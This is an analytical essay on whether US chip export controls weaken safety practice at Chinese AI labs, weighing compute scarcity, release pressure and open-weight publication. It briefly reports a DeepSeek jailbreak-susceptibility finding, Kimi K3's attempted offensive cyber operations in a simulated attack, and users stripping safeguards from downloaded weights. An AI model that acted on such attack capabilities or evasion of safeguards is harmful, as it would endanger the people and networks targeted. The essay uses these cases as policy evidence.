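# Do chip export controls cause weak safety practice at Chinese AI labs? Separating them from other causes

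## Chip controls, Chinese AI labs and the question of cause

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the specialised chips used to train and run advanced AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. Chinese companies have nonetheless become the main rivals of the leading American AI labs. They publish far less than those labs about their models' dangers and how they guard against them, and their internal safety rules look weaker.

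One explanation for these facts is that a lab short of computing power (compute) uses what it has to build and sell models instead of doing safety work. Other possible causes are the labs' habit of giving their models away, the rush to release, the priorities of Chinese regulators, and the labs' culture and staff. The cause matters for policy. If the controls are a large part of it, loosening them might improve safety somewhat. If they are not, loosening them would mostly help the labs build more capable models without making them more careful.

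### What the controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, sets the chip controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces them to an interim rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. BIS has since extended them to more kinds of device, design technology and equipment, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anyone shipping a covered item to China needs a licence, and BIS long presumed that it would refuse one for the strongest chips.

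The requirement depends on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement covers chips for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a supplier cannot freely sell them to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule that restricted this on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Chinese technology columnist 大G看科技 calculates in *英伟达叫停东南亚四国发货* (2026) that this equals about 330 of Nvidia's B200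 chips, too few to complete a present-day training run. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

### How Chinese labs still get compute

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (first shipped in 2022) that would supply the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the Chinese total at about 2.8 million (90 per cent range 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world's stock. Most of that comes from domestic chips and from chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

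Some of the stock reached China before the export rules changed. Those rules govern new supply, so the older chips can still be used. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites reports that China legally imported around a million chips in 2024 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Before Washington began requiring a licence for one such chip, the H20, in April 2025, China had bought almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents by the count in *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI.

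The United States also currently permits some chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A month later BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the recent rule change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. But US permission has not always led to deliveries. When the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, the Chinese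 government restricted imports of the chip.

Chinese-made chips replace some of the supply lost to export controls. Huawei makes the most important line, Ascend, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* lists Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlun among the others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor, which Chinese factories cannot yet make in quantity. Huawei's chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* equates 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

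Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the compute in the country, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect is unknown.

For the most advanced models, the most important channel may be offshore compute, meaning chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent or use remotely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. 大G看科技 cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese companies could have access to about 1.05 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026, three quarters of them in South-East Asia. That channel is now narrowing. AsiaOne reported in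 *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) that Chinese firms hurried to rent Nvidia capacity before any new rule arrived. Since the rule took effect, Nvidia has told partners in the region of a temporary halt in shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

Chinese labs have a good deal of compute, but much less than their American rivals, and their supply of more is uncertain. Export controls are only one possible cause of compute scarcity. A lab can also be short of chips because it lacks money, because Beijing blocks an import, or because a new product is suddenly popular. AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may sit unused, which it attributes partly to bad management by state-owned firms. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, however, Everlyn, Patel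 and Schaabi (2026), who mapped more than a thousand Chinese data centres, call the belief that they stand empty a lazy assumption.

### The nine developers

Most of the discussion concerns nine companies. Four are large companies with major businesses outside AI, and five are start-ups whose survival depends on their models.

| Developer | Kind | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Giant (online retail, cloud computing) | Qwen |
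| ByteDance | Giant (TikTok and its Chinese twin, Douyin) | Doubao, Seedance |
| Tencent | Giant (WeChat, games) | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Giant (web search) | Ernie |
| DeepSeek | Start-up that grew out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Kimi |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Start-up with roots in Tsinghua University | GLM |
| MiniMax | Start-up | MiniMax, Hailuo |
| StepFun | Start-up | Step |

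The big platforms are much larger than the stand-alone labs. Everlyn and colleagues report 345 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, values the stand-alone labs at about $160 billion combined and the big platforms that back them at more than $1.5 trillion. This backing blurs the line between the two groups, because a start-up partly owned by a big platform may also have access to its cloud.

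Chips are a problem for both groups, in different ways. According to 大G看科技, Tencent signed a five-year lease with Oracle for about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $7 billion, and lost it about five weeks later after American officials raised concerns. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after releasing its Kimi K3 model because it had too little compute to serve them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A founder has reasons to say this in public, but Liang did at least name the specific shortage.

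### Safety practice and safety disclosure

Safety practice, as the term is used here, means what a developer does to find and reduce harm from its models. It has four parts:

- **Testing** is the search for dangerous behaviour before and after release. It includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
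- **Safeguards** are the measures that stop a model from doing harm: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in and out, watching for misuse.
- **Governance** covers who decides, and by what rules. A safety framework, for instance, is a published policy that names the risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.
- **Research** is work on problems that no one has solved yet, such as how to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it is under test.

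The four parts of safety practice need different resources. Running many tests takes chips and staff time, but giving a safety officer the power to stop a release takes neither. Anyone who argues that scarce compute weakens safety practice therefore has to specify which part they mean.

Safety disclosure is what a developer publishes about its safety practice in technical reports, framework documents and research papers. Nearly all outside evidence on Chinese labs measures disclosure, because practice happens inside the company. Outsiders can count the reports that mention a biological-weapons test, but they can't count unreported tests or observe internal discussions about delaying a release. Safeguards are a partial exception, since anyone with access to a released model can try to get harmful answers out of it. The results show how the model behaves but reveal little about how hard the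 lab tried to make it safe.

If a lab's technical report doesn't mention a safety test, that is some evidence that nobody ran one, since a lab with reassuring results has a commercial reason to publish them. But the evidence is weak, because Chinese and American developers both leave out even basic facts. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that developers seldom state which chips they used for training. Zhipu was the only notable lab it could record using Huawei's.

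The controls could also reduce disclosure without changing safety practice. A lab that relies on smuggled chips, or on chips leased abroad in a deal American officials might object to, has a reason to publish less about how it made and tested a model. Researchers who looked only at publications would then wrongly conclude that the controls had weakened safety, when the lab had only become more secretive.

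### What it would mean for the controls to be the cause

The causal question is how these labs' safety practice would differ if the chip controls did not exist and events had otherwise run their course. Let *P*₁ be a lab's actual safety practice and *P*₀ its practice in a world without the controls. The effect of the controls on that lab is *P*₁ − *P*₀. The size of this effect could be zero, and it could differ between labs such as ByteDance and StepFun. The effect could even be positive, if chip scarcity slowed a lab down enough to give its testers more time.

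Only *P*₁ exists. *P*₀ is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause in question, so researchers have to infer it. For example, suppose a town rations flour and one bakery's bread gets worse.

The counterfactual is the bread that the same bakery would have baked in the same months without rationing. Last year's bread is a poor substitute, because other things may have changed since. Perhaps a war led the town to ration flour and also took away the head baker. The war is then a confounder, a separate factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can make one seem to cause the other. Or perhaps the baker, short of flour, switched to a thinner dough, which made the bread bad. The thinner dough is then a mediator, a step through which rationing affects the bread.

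The distinction matters because an investigator needs to account for the war but not for the thin dough. An investigator who ignores the war will blame rationing for the loss of the baker. But comparing this bakery only with others that use the same thin dough will show no effect of rationing, because the thin dough is how rationing had its effect.

Worsening relations between Washington and Beijing are a likely confounder, since they helped bring about the controls and may also have made Chinese labs less willing to work with Western safety organisations. The release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be a mediator. A lab with too few chips to serve its own customers may let other people run its model on their hardware, where the lab's filters and monitoring no longer apply. But labs also release open weights to win users and reputation, and might have done so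 however many chips they had. The decision to release can therefore be partly a result of the controls and partly a separate cause of weak safety practice, and no statistical method can measure how much of each without information on why the lab made it.

A China where "all else had run its course" would differ from today's in more than its supply of Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers works through the counterfactual for the chip industry and concludes that the country would be very different. In 2019 SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits, and would probably have bought many more. It would likely have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC in Taiwan. Dutch and American pressure stopped that first sale three years before the October 2022 rules, so the size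 of the effect also depends on which restrictions one assumes were absent. The question here concerns the chip controls that began in 2022, taken together.

### Lab practice and world risk

A different claim often travels under a similar name. In Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter post, the reasoning is that existential risk grows as powerful AI spreads to more hands, that controls limit the spread, and that they therefore reduce the risk. This is a claim about danger to the world. It would hold even if every Chinese lab were as careful as the best American one, and it makes no prediction about how many tests a lab runs. (The US government gives a third rationale: BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.)

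Chip controls could weaken safety practice at Chinese labs and still lower the risk to the world. In an invented example, Chinese labs without controls build ten models capable of causing a disaster, each with a 2 per cent chance of doing so. With controls they build only five, but because the labs are hurried and short of compute, each model has a 3 per cent chance. The risk per model is half as high again, but the expected number of disasters falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The result depends on how much the controls slow the labs down, and AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that they had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. If the labs build all ten models despite the controls, at 3 per cent each, the expected number rises to 0.30.

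The Silicon Ranch post answers an essay by Zilan Qian, who objects to calling export controls "AI safety" at all. Qian argues that the label damages cooperation because it leads Americans to assume that their Chinese colleagues will also support a policy aimed at China. A related but stronger argument is that a country under containment will be less willing to take safety advice from the country containing it. This argument concerns lab practice and doesn't depend on a chip shortage, since a lab with plenty of compute could resent the controls just as much.

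Silicon Ranch replies that different people can do the two jobs, with government bodies handling the controls while groups such as METR, an American evaluator of AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, talk to the labs. Some of that engagement, including on safety frameworks, has succeeded while the controls were in force, and Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. The successful engagement shows that the controls have not ended contact with the labs, but not how much more there would have been without them.

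## The argument that scarce chips weaken safety work

In July 2026 several people at the World AI Conference in Shanghai told Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe. They argued that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would supply more compute if it really cared about safety. Graylin reports this in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

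Graylin calls the shortage a managed condition rather than a crisis, because the labs have adapted by using Nvidia chips offshore and doing engineering work on Chinese ones. So the labs have enough computing power to test their models, but they still have to give something up, and safety work may be the easiest thing to drop.

Graylin does not name the speakers or describe any particular test that a lab abandoned. He is also a critic of the controls, and earlier that month Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI. His contacts would gain from a larger supply of chips, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them wrong.

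Lack of money also contributes to the chip shortage, as Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

A shortage of chips, or resentment of the controls themselves, might weaken safety work in four ways.

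### Less compute left for testing

Testing a model means running it many times on the same chips that a lab needs for research and for serving customers. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American compute exceeds China's by 10 to 100 times and said that "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Zhipu had similar trouble the next month, when it limited sales of its coding subscription and still could not meet demand, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026).

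Lin was explaining why Alibaba does less next-generation research than OpenAI, and he gave no figure for safety testing. The argument extends his point to testing, on the grounds that if serving customers takes chips from research, it probably takes them from testing too.

How much chip controls reduce safety testing depends on what a lab chooses to cut. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for customers, 27 for research and 3 for safety tests, and the controls take away 10 units. If the lab cuts everything in proportion, testing falls to 2.7 units, which hardly matters. If it puts customers and research first, testing falls to zero. If a regulator requires a fixed set of tests, testing stays at 3 units and the lab has to cut research or customer use instead.

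Spending figures show that customers don't take most of the compute everywhere. Epoch AI compared what three companies paid for research and development compute with what they paid to serve users:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Zhipu | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |

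The two Chinese start-ups put a larger share into research than Anthropic did, and most of that money paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of released models took only 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Zhipu, over periods that partly overlap with those in the table. These rough estimates suggest that safety tests at these labs competed mainly with other research, and that managers chose between them.

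Zhipu's spending has since shifted towards serving customers. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that cost of sales rose from 96 million yuan a year earlier to 702 million, mostly because of computing fees, while research spending rose from 1,595 million to 2,131 million. Both totals include more than compute, and neither lists safety testing separately.

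The argument is stronger for small labs, because a thorough set of dangerous-capability evaluations costs about the same whoever runs it and so takes up more of a small budget. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

If scarce chips weaken safety work, labs should first drop the tests that use the most compute, such as long trials of a model working on its own. Measures that need little compute, such as giving someone the power to stop a release, should be about as common in China as in the United States. Testing should also increase when a lab gets more chips. The explanation looks doubtful if the measures that need little compute are missing too, or if labs with plenty of chips test no more than the others.

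Evidence from Zhipu counts against this argument. In its interim results, the company advertises scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym, two benchmarks of hacking ability that measure something close to what a dangerous-capability evaluation for cyberattacks would. It also reports hiring outside teams to attack its safeguards before releasing model weights. Zhipu had been turning customers away for lack of compute but still had enough for these tests, which also help sell a cybersecurity product. This suggests that a lab's reasons for testing matter as well as its supply of chips.

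### Engineers busy with domestic chips

Compute may be a small part of the cost of safety testing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that safety tests would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a leading model. It also reports lab employees' view that most of the burden would be complexity and personnel. A lab short on engineers' time might therefore test less even if it had spare chips.

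Code written for Nvidia's chips needs substantial rewriting to run well on Huawei's. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek later spent months working with Huawei and Cambricon to move its V4 model to Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*. Zhipu's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company was speeding up its own move to domestic chips to meet rising demand, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters. Zhipu had only 981 permanent employees in June, so any large engineering project draws on a small staff.

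It is less clear that the engineers who adapt software to domestic chips would otherwise do safety work. Someone who tunes chip software could build systems that run thousands of tests, but probably couldn't design a test for biological weapons risks. AI has also made the adaptation faster. Zhipu reports that an agent running on its GLM-5.3 model halved the time needed to develop basic routines for its domestic chips.

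The Chinese government has also pushed labs to switch. The Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. Chan argues that American restrictions led Beijing to make self-sufficiency a priority, so part of that encouragement may be an indirect effect of the controls. But China had been trying to build its own chip industry since 2014, long before the controls began.

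If scarce chips weaken safety work by diverting engineers, safety work should dip while a lab adapts its models to domestic chips and recover afterwards. Labs that stay on Nvidia chips abroad should do more safety work than labs that switch, and labs that switch should advertise for chip specialists ahead of safety researchers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found continued reliance on Nvidia alongside work on domestic alternatives across six companies, so most labs probably divert only some of their engineers' time this way. If a lab that has barely touched domestic chips does as little safety testing as DeepSeek, the diversion of engineers can't explain much.

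### The pressure of being behind

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the same Beijing summit that the gap between Chinese and American models might still be widening. Lin was also pessimistic about Chinese companies' chances of major breakthroughs in the next three to five years, and people at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly shared that view (Business Today, 2026).

A lab that trails its rivals has a reason to hurry, because its new model attracts attention only until a rival releases a better one. A month of testing may use up much of the time the model has to win customers. Some tests take weeks no matter how many chips a lab has, because experts have to read the answers or outside evaluators need time with the model. Zhipu released six versions of GLM in about eleven months and told investors that what matters is who can "bring more capable models to market at a faster pace".

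The controls are only one reason these labs feel behind. Yao Shunyu, a principal researcher at Tencent, told the summit that China also has too few business customers willing to pay and too few people willing to take risks. He considered the lack of risk-taking more important. Tang described Chinese labs as constantly chasing one another, and they would do that however many Nvidia chips they had.

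If Chinese labs rush because they are behind, we would expect them to shorten the time between finishing and releasing a model after export controls tighten or an American rival pulls ahead. We would also expect them to drop slow tests before quick ones, even when the slow tests need little compute, and to test for longer as they catch up. If the leading American labs cut their testing just as much when competition increases, the rush probably comes from competition in general.

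### Distrust of American advice

Chinese labs that resent the controls could come to resent American safety advice too, partly because some arguments for the controls are about safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the AI Diffusion Framework, an American rule meant to keep Chinese firms from getting restricted hardware anywhere in the world, to "compute governance". This is the idea that governments can manage the risks of AI by controlling access to chips. If a Chinese lab thinks the people recommending safety tests also recommended cutting off its chips, it may see the tests as another way to slow it down.

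Graylin found that export controls and American blacklists of Chinese firms had replaced tariffs as the main grievance, and he considers distrust the biggest obstacle to cooperation. But his contacts doubted that the United States would keep its agreements, which is different from doubting that a test for biological-weapons knowledge is useful. Several of them, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

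Some Chinese lab leaders still borrow American safety ideas. Tang has called safety the "fundamental precondition" for the technology's continued existence, according to the newsletter Inferential Gap, which traces his thinking to warnings from American lab leaders and research concepts from American labs. His views show that the controls haven't discredited American safety research for everyone, though they don't show what his company does.

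Chinese labs might also distrust the advice because of who gives it. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. That suspicion would exist even without chip controls.

If the controls have lowered trust, we would expect Chinese labs to cut contact with American evaluators after each new rule, and to accept a test from Singapore or Shanghai more readily than the same test from California. They might then run different tests rather than fewer. If they ignore Chinese safety researchers just as much as American ones, distrust of America is a poor explanation for weak safety practice.

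### Why the controls might change nothing, or even help

Graylin also reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. If that is right, a lab will run only the tests that officials require, however many chips it has.

A separate Asia Society commentary defends the controls, arguing that more compute would help Chinese labs train models and serve them to the world. It treats the labs' current difficulties as the purpose of the policy. The commentary doesn't discuss safety testing, but one of its examples is relevant. When demand overwhelmed Zhipu's servers, the company cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of their previous daily number. A lab in that position would probably use its next shipment of chips to let those customers in rather than for more safety testing.

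Safety testing has also grown in China while the controls have been in force. Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference and wrote about it alongside Graylin, describes a growing network of universities, standards bodies and government-backed institutes that evaluate AI models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass system alone covers hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can require companies to let it test their models before release, so the growth may not have changed much inside the companies.

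Slower releases could also give testers more time. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its offshore compute. A ten-person safety team would then have at least 120 person-months for each major model instead of 60. Outside researchers would also have more time to study the previous model, and regulators to write rules for the next one.

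This benefit depends on what a lab does while it waits. DeepSeek's V4 came out late, and a social media account linked to Chinese state television attributed the delay to months spent reworking software for Huawei's chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers), but it still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model. So a delayed flagship may not pause releases or free up engineers, and a lab that is already late has more reason to skip the last round of tests. If Moonshot's next major model does take a year, outsiders can compare its reported testing with Kimi K3's.

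## The argument from open-weight business models and release pressure

A lab with all the chips it wanted might still do little safety work if its business gave it no reason to. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models and release new models in quick succession. Either practice could weaken safety work by itself, but it could also result from the chip shortage, so this explanation is hard to separate from the previous one.

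### What a lab gives up when it publishes weights

American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so every request passes through the lab's own systems. The lab can filter answers, watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It has none of these powers over a copy that someone else runs. Anyone with enough computing power can use that copy however they like, including for cyberattacks, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

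Users can also quickly strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, as Forkast notes in its coverage of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and copy K3's 1.4 terabytes of files to other sites. A lab that discovers a danger after release therefore can't take the model back. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but a licence won't stop someone who is already planning a crime.

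The lab also earns little from careful deployment. A company that sells access to a closed model may lose customers after a scandal, but people who run a downloaded model on their own machines usually pay the lab nothing. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), Chinese open-weight developers hope instead that a large user base will lead to sales of their other products. *Beyond DeepSeek* also cites a US government evaluation that found DeepSeek's models 12 times more susceptible, on average, to jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than comparable American ones. This finding fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a lab can train a model to resist jailbreaks whether or not it publishes the weights.

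Safety work before release ought to matter more when a lab publishes its weights, because it is the lab's last chance to make the model safer. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's launch post as unusually frank about how it measured and cut the model's ability to write working exploits. Moonshot did this work even though it was short of chips and had committed to publishing the weights.

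### Whether outsiders can do the testing

Defenders of open release reply that it lets other people look for dangers, a point Meinhardt and colleagues also make. Kimi K3 is an example. Government agencies tested it before its weights came out, but could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. They still found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Now that such tests no longer depend on Moonshot's hosting once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can run them without asking the company.

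But this testing comes after release, when nobody can withdraw the model. The weights also may not reveal what data the lab used or how it developed the model. A lab that expects outsiders to test its models might do less testing itself, so its safety practice could get worse even as the public learns more about the model.

Labs that publish weights differ a good deal in what they publish about safety. Meinhardt and colleagues compare four open-weight model families from 2025. DeepSeek added a 12-page safety report to the peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Meinhardt and colleagues list detailed benchmark results but mention no safety section. Publishing weights can't explain this difference, since all four labs did so. Moonshot's report came out two and a half weeks after the model,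 so people were downloading K2 before they could read about its safety tests.

### Where the release pressure comes from

Labs watch their rivals' launch dates. *Eight Days in China*, White's account of visiting Chinese labs in April 2026, lists five open releases in five days: Moonshot's on the 20th, Alibaba's and Xiaomi's on the 22nd, Ant Group's on the 23rd and DeepSeek's on the 24th. The timing may be partly chance, and it doesn't show that any of these labs skipped a test.

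Alibaba's response to DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a clearer case of rushing. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, later said his AI team had cancelled its holidays and slept at the office until it had a competitive model. Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* recounts that the company released Qwen 2.5 Max on 28 January, the eve of Chinese New Year. Eight days is very little time for safety testing, though Alibaba may have started some of it before R1 appeared.

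White's account gives some evidence against the idea that labs have no time to spare. An engineer at Zhipu told him that he gets a month before each launch to make sure that two popular open-source programs for running models will support the new one from the first day. Zhipu could presumably schedule a month of safety testing alongside that work.

Low prices add to the pressure. In January 2026 Moonshot charged about $1.20 per million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) for Kimi K2.5. OpenAI charged $4.81 for GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. Competition is also intense, with 820 language models registered with China's internet regulator by early 2026. A lab with thin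 margins has less to spend on work that customers don't see.

Several labs have also turned to the stock market. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about $558 million, and MiniMax raised $619 million there the same month. StepFun planned a $500 million listing, and Moonshot was considering one. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* describes some of these listings as rushed, by companies that were running short of money. A company about to sell shares has a reason to release a new model first. White reports that in April China's economic planning agency also told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment that the agency had not approved, which made private money harder to find.

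The field has also been shrinking. The exhibition at the 2025 World AI Conference featured more than 100 models, and Graylin and colleagues report that the number has since fallen dramatically. A start-up that isn't sure of surviving could fail because of one late model. But new competitors are arriving too. Three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun building their own models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. Start-ups may therefore face richer competitors as weak rivals drop out and big companies enter.

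DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu described his experience of this race in a September 2026 blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level routines that make chips run models efficiently, and expects AI to match him within a year. He says he continues because other companies' models would advance even if he slowed down, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

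Liu was explaining why he keeps doing his job, and he did not say that DeepSeek skips safety tests. But a manager could use the same reasoning to argue against delaying a release for a month of testing, since one lab's delay would not slow the others. This reasoning would apply however many chips the lab had.

### A separate cause, or an effect of the controls

Suppose researchers find that Chinese labs' safety practice worsened after the chip controls began, and that more labs were publishing weights by then. Two causal paths could connect these facts:

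- **Openness as a separate cause:** labs want users and reputation → they publish weights → they lose control of how people use their models. The chip controls have their own effect on safety practice, if any.
- **Openness as a mediator:** chip controls → labs have too few chips to serve users worldwide → they publish weights so that other companies can run the models → they lose control of how people use them.

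The total effect of export controls on safety practice includes any change that happens because they lead more labs to publish weights. The direct effect is the part that would remain if the controls had no influence on whether labs published.

In an invented example, researchers score each lab's safety practice out of 100. Publishing weights lowers a lab's score by 20 points, and the controls directly lower every lab's score by another 4.

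| | Labs that publish weights | Their score | Other labs' score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 40% | 30 | 50 | 42 |
| After the controls | 80% | 26 | 46 | 30 |

The average falls by 12 points. But a researcher who controls for openness, comparing open labs with open labs and closed labs with closed labs, finds a fall of only 4 points in each group. If the export controls caused the increase in publishing, their total effect is 12 points, and this researcher has missed 8 of them. Those 8 points come from the 40 per cent of labs that switched to publishing, each of which lost 20 points by switching.

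If the same labs would have switched anyway, perhaps because DeepSeek's success made open release fashionable, then the controls account for a loss of only 4 points. A researcher who did not adjust for openness would attribute three times that loss to them. The table is identical in both cases, so a researcher needs evidence about why the labs switched to know which number is right.

Controlling for openness can also create an error. Suppose some labs publish because they are short of chips, and others because their founders believe in openness. Open labs with plenty of chips will then mostly have founders who believe in openness. If those founders also care more than most about safety, a comparison among open labs will make chip shortages look more harmful to safety than they are.

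It is also hard to tell how much of the labs' haste comes from the controls. Even without them, Chinese labs would probably compete with one another and customers would probably be reluctant to pay. The controls may be part of the reason fewer labs are competing. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that relying on less efficient domestic chips makes training more expensive, which drives poorer labs out sooner. Labs also need outside money partly because computing is expensive, but it was Beijing that discouraged them from taking it from Americans.

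### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

In the opinion piece *Has the AI race shifted*, Shao and Graylin (2026) write that American policy "forced" Chinese companies into open release, and that overseas cloud companies now do much of the work of running the models. Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist, is more cautious. He told Scientific American for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the controls make openness more attractive to the labs but don't fully explain it.

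Kimi K3 shows how that could work. Moonshot was turning away new subscribers when it promised to publish the model's weights within ten days of the launch, and Chan expected large hosting companies to offer the model on their own chips. The shortage can't have prompted Moonshot's policy of publishing weights, because the company had already published those of Kimi K2 in July 2025, but it may have been a reason to continue.

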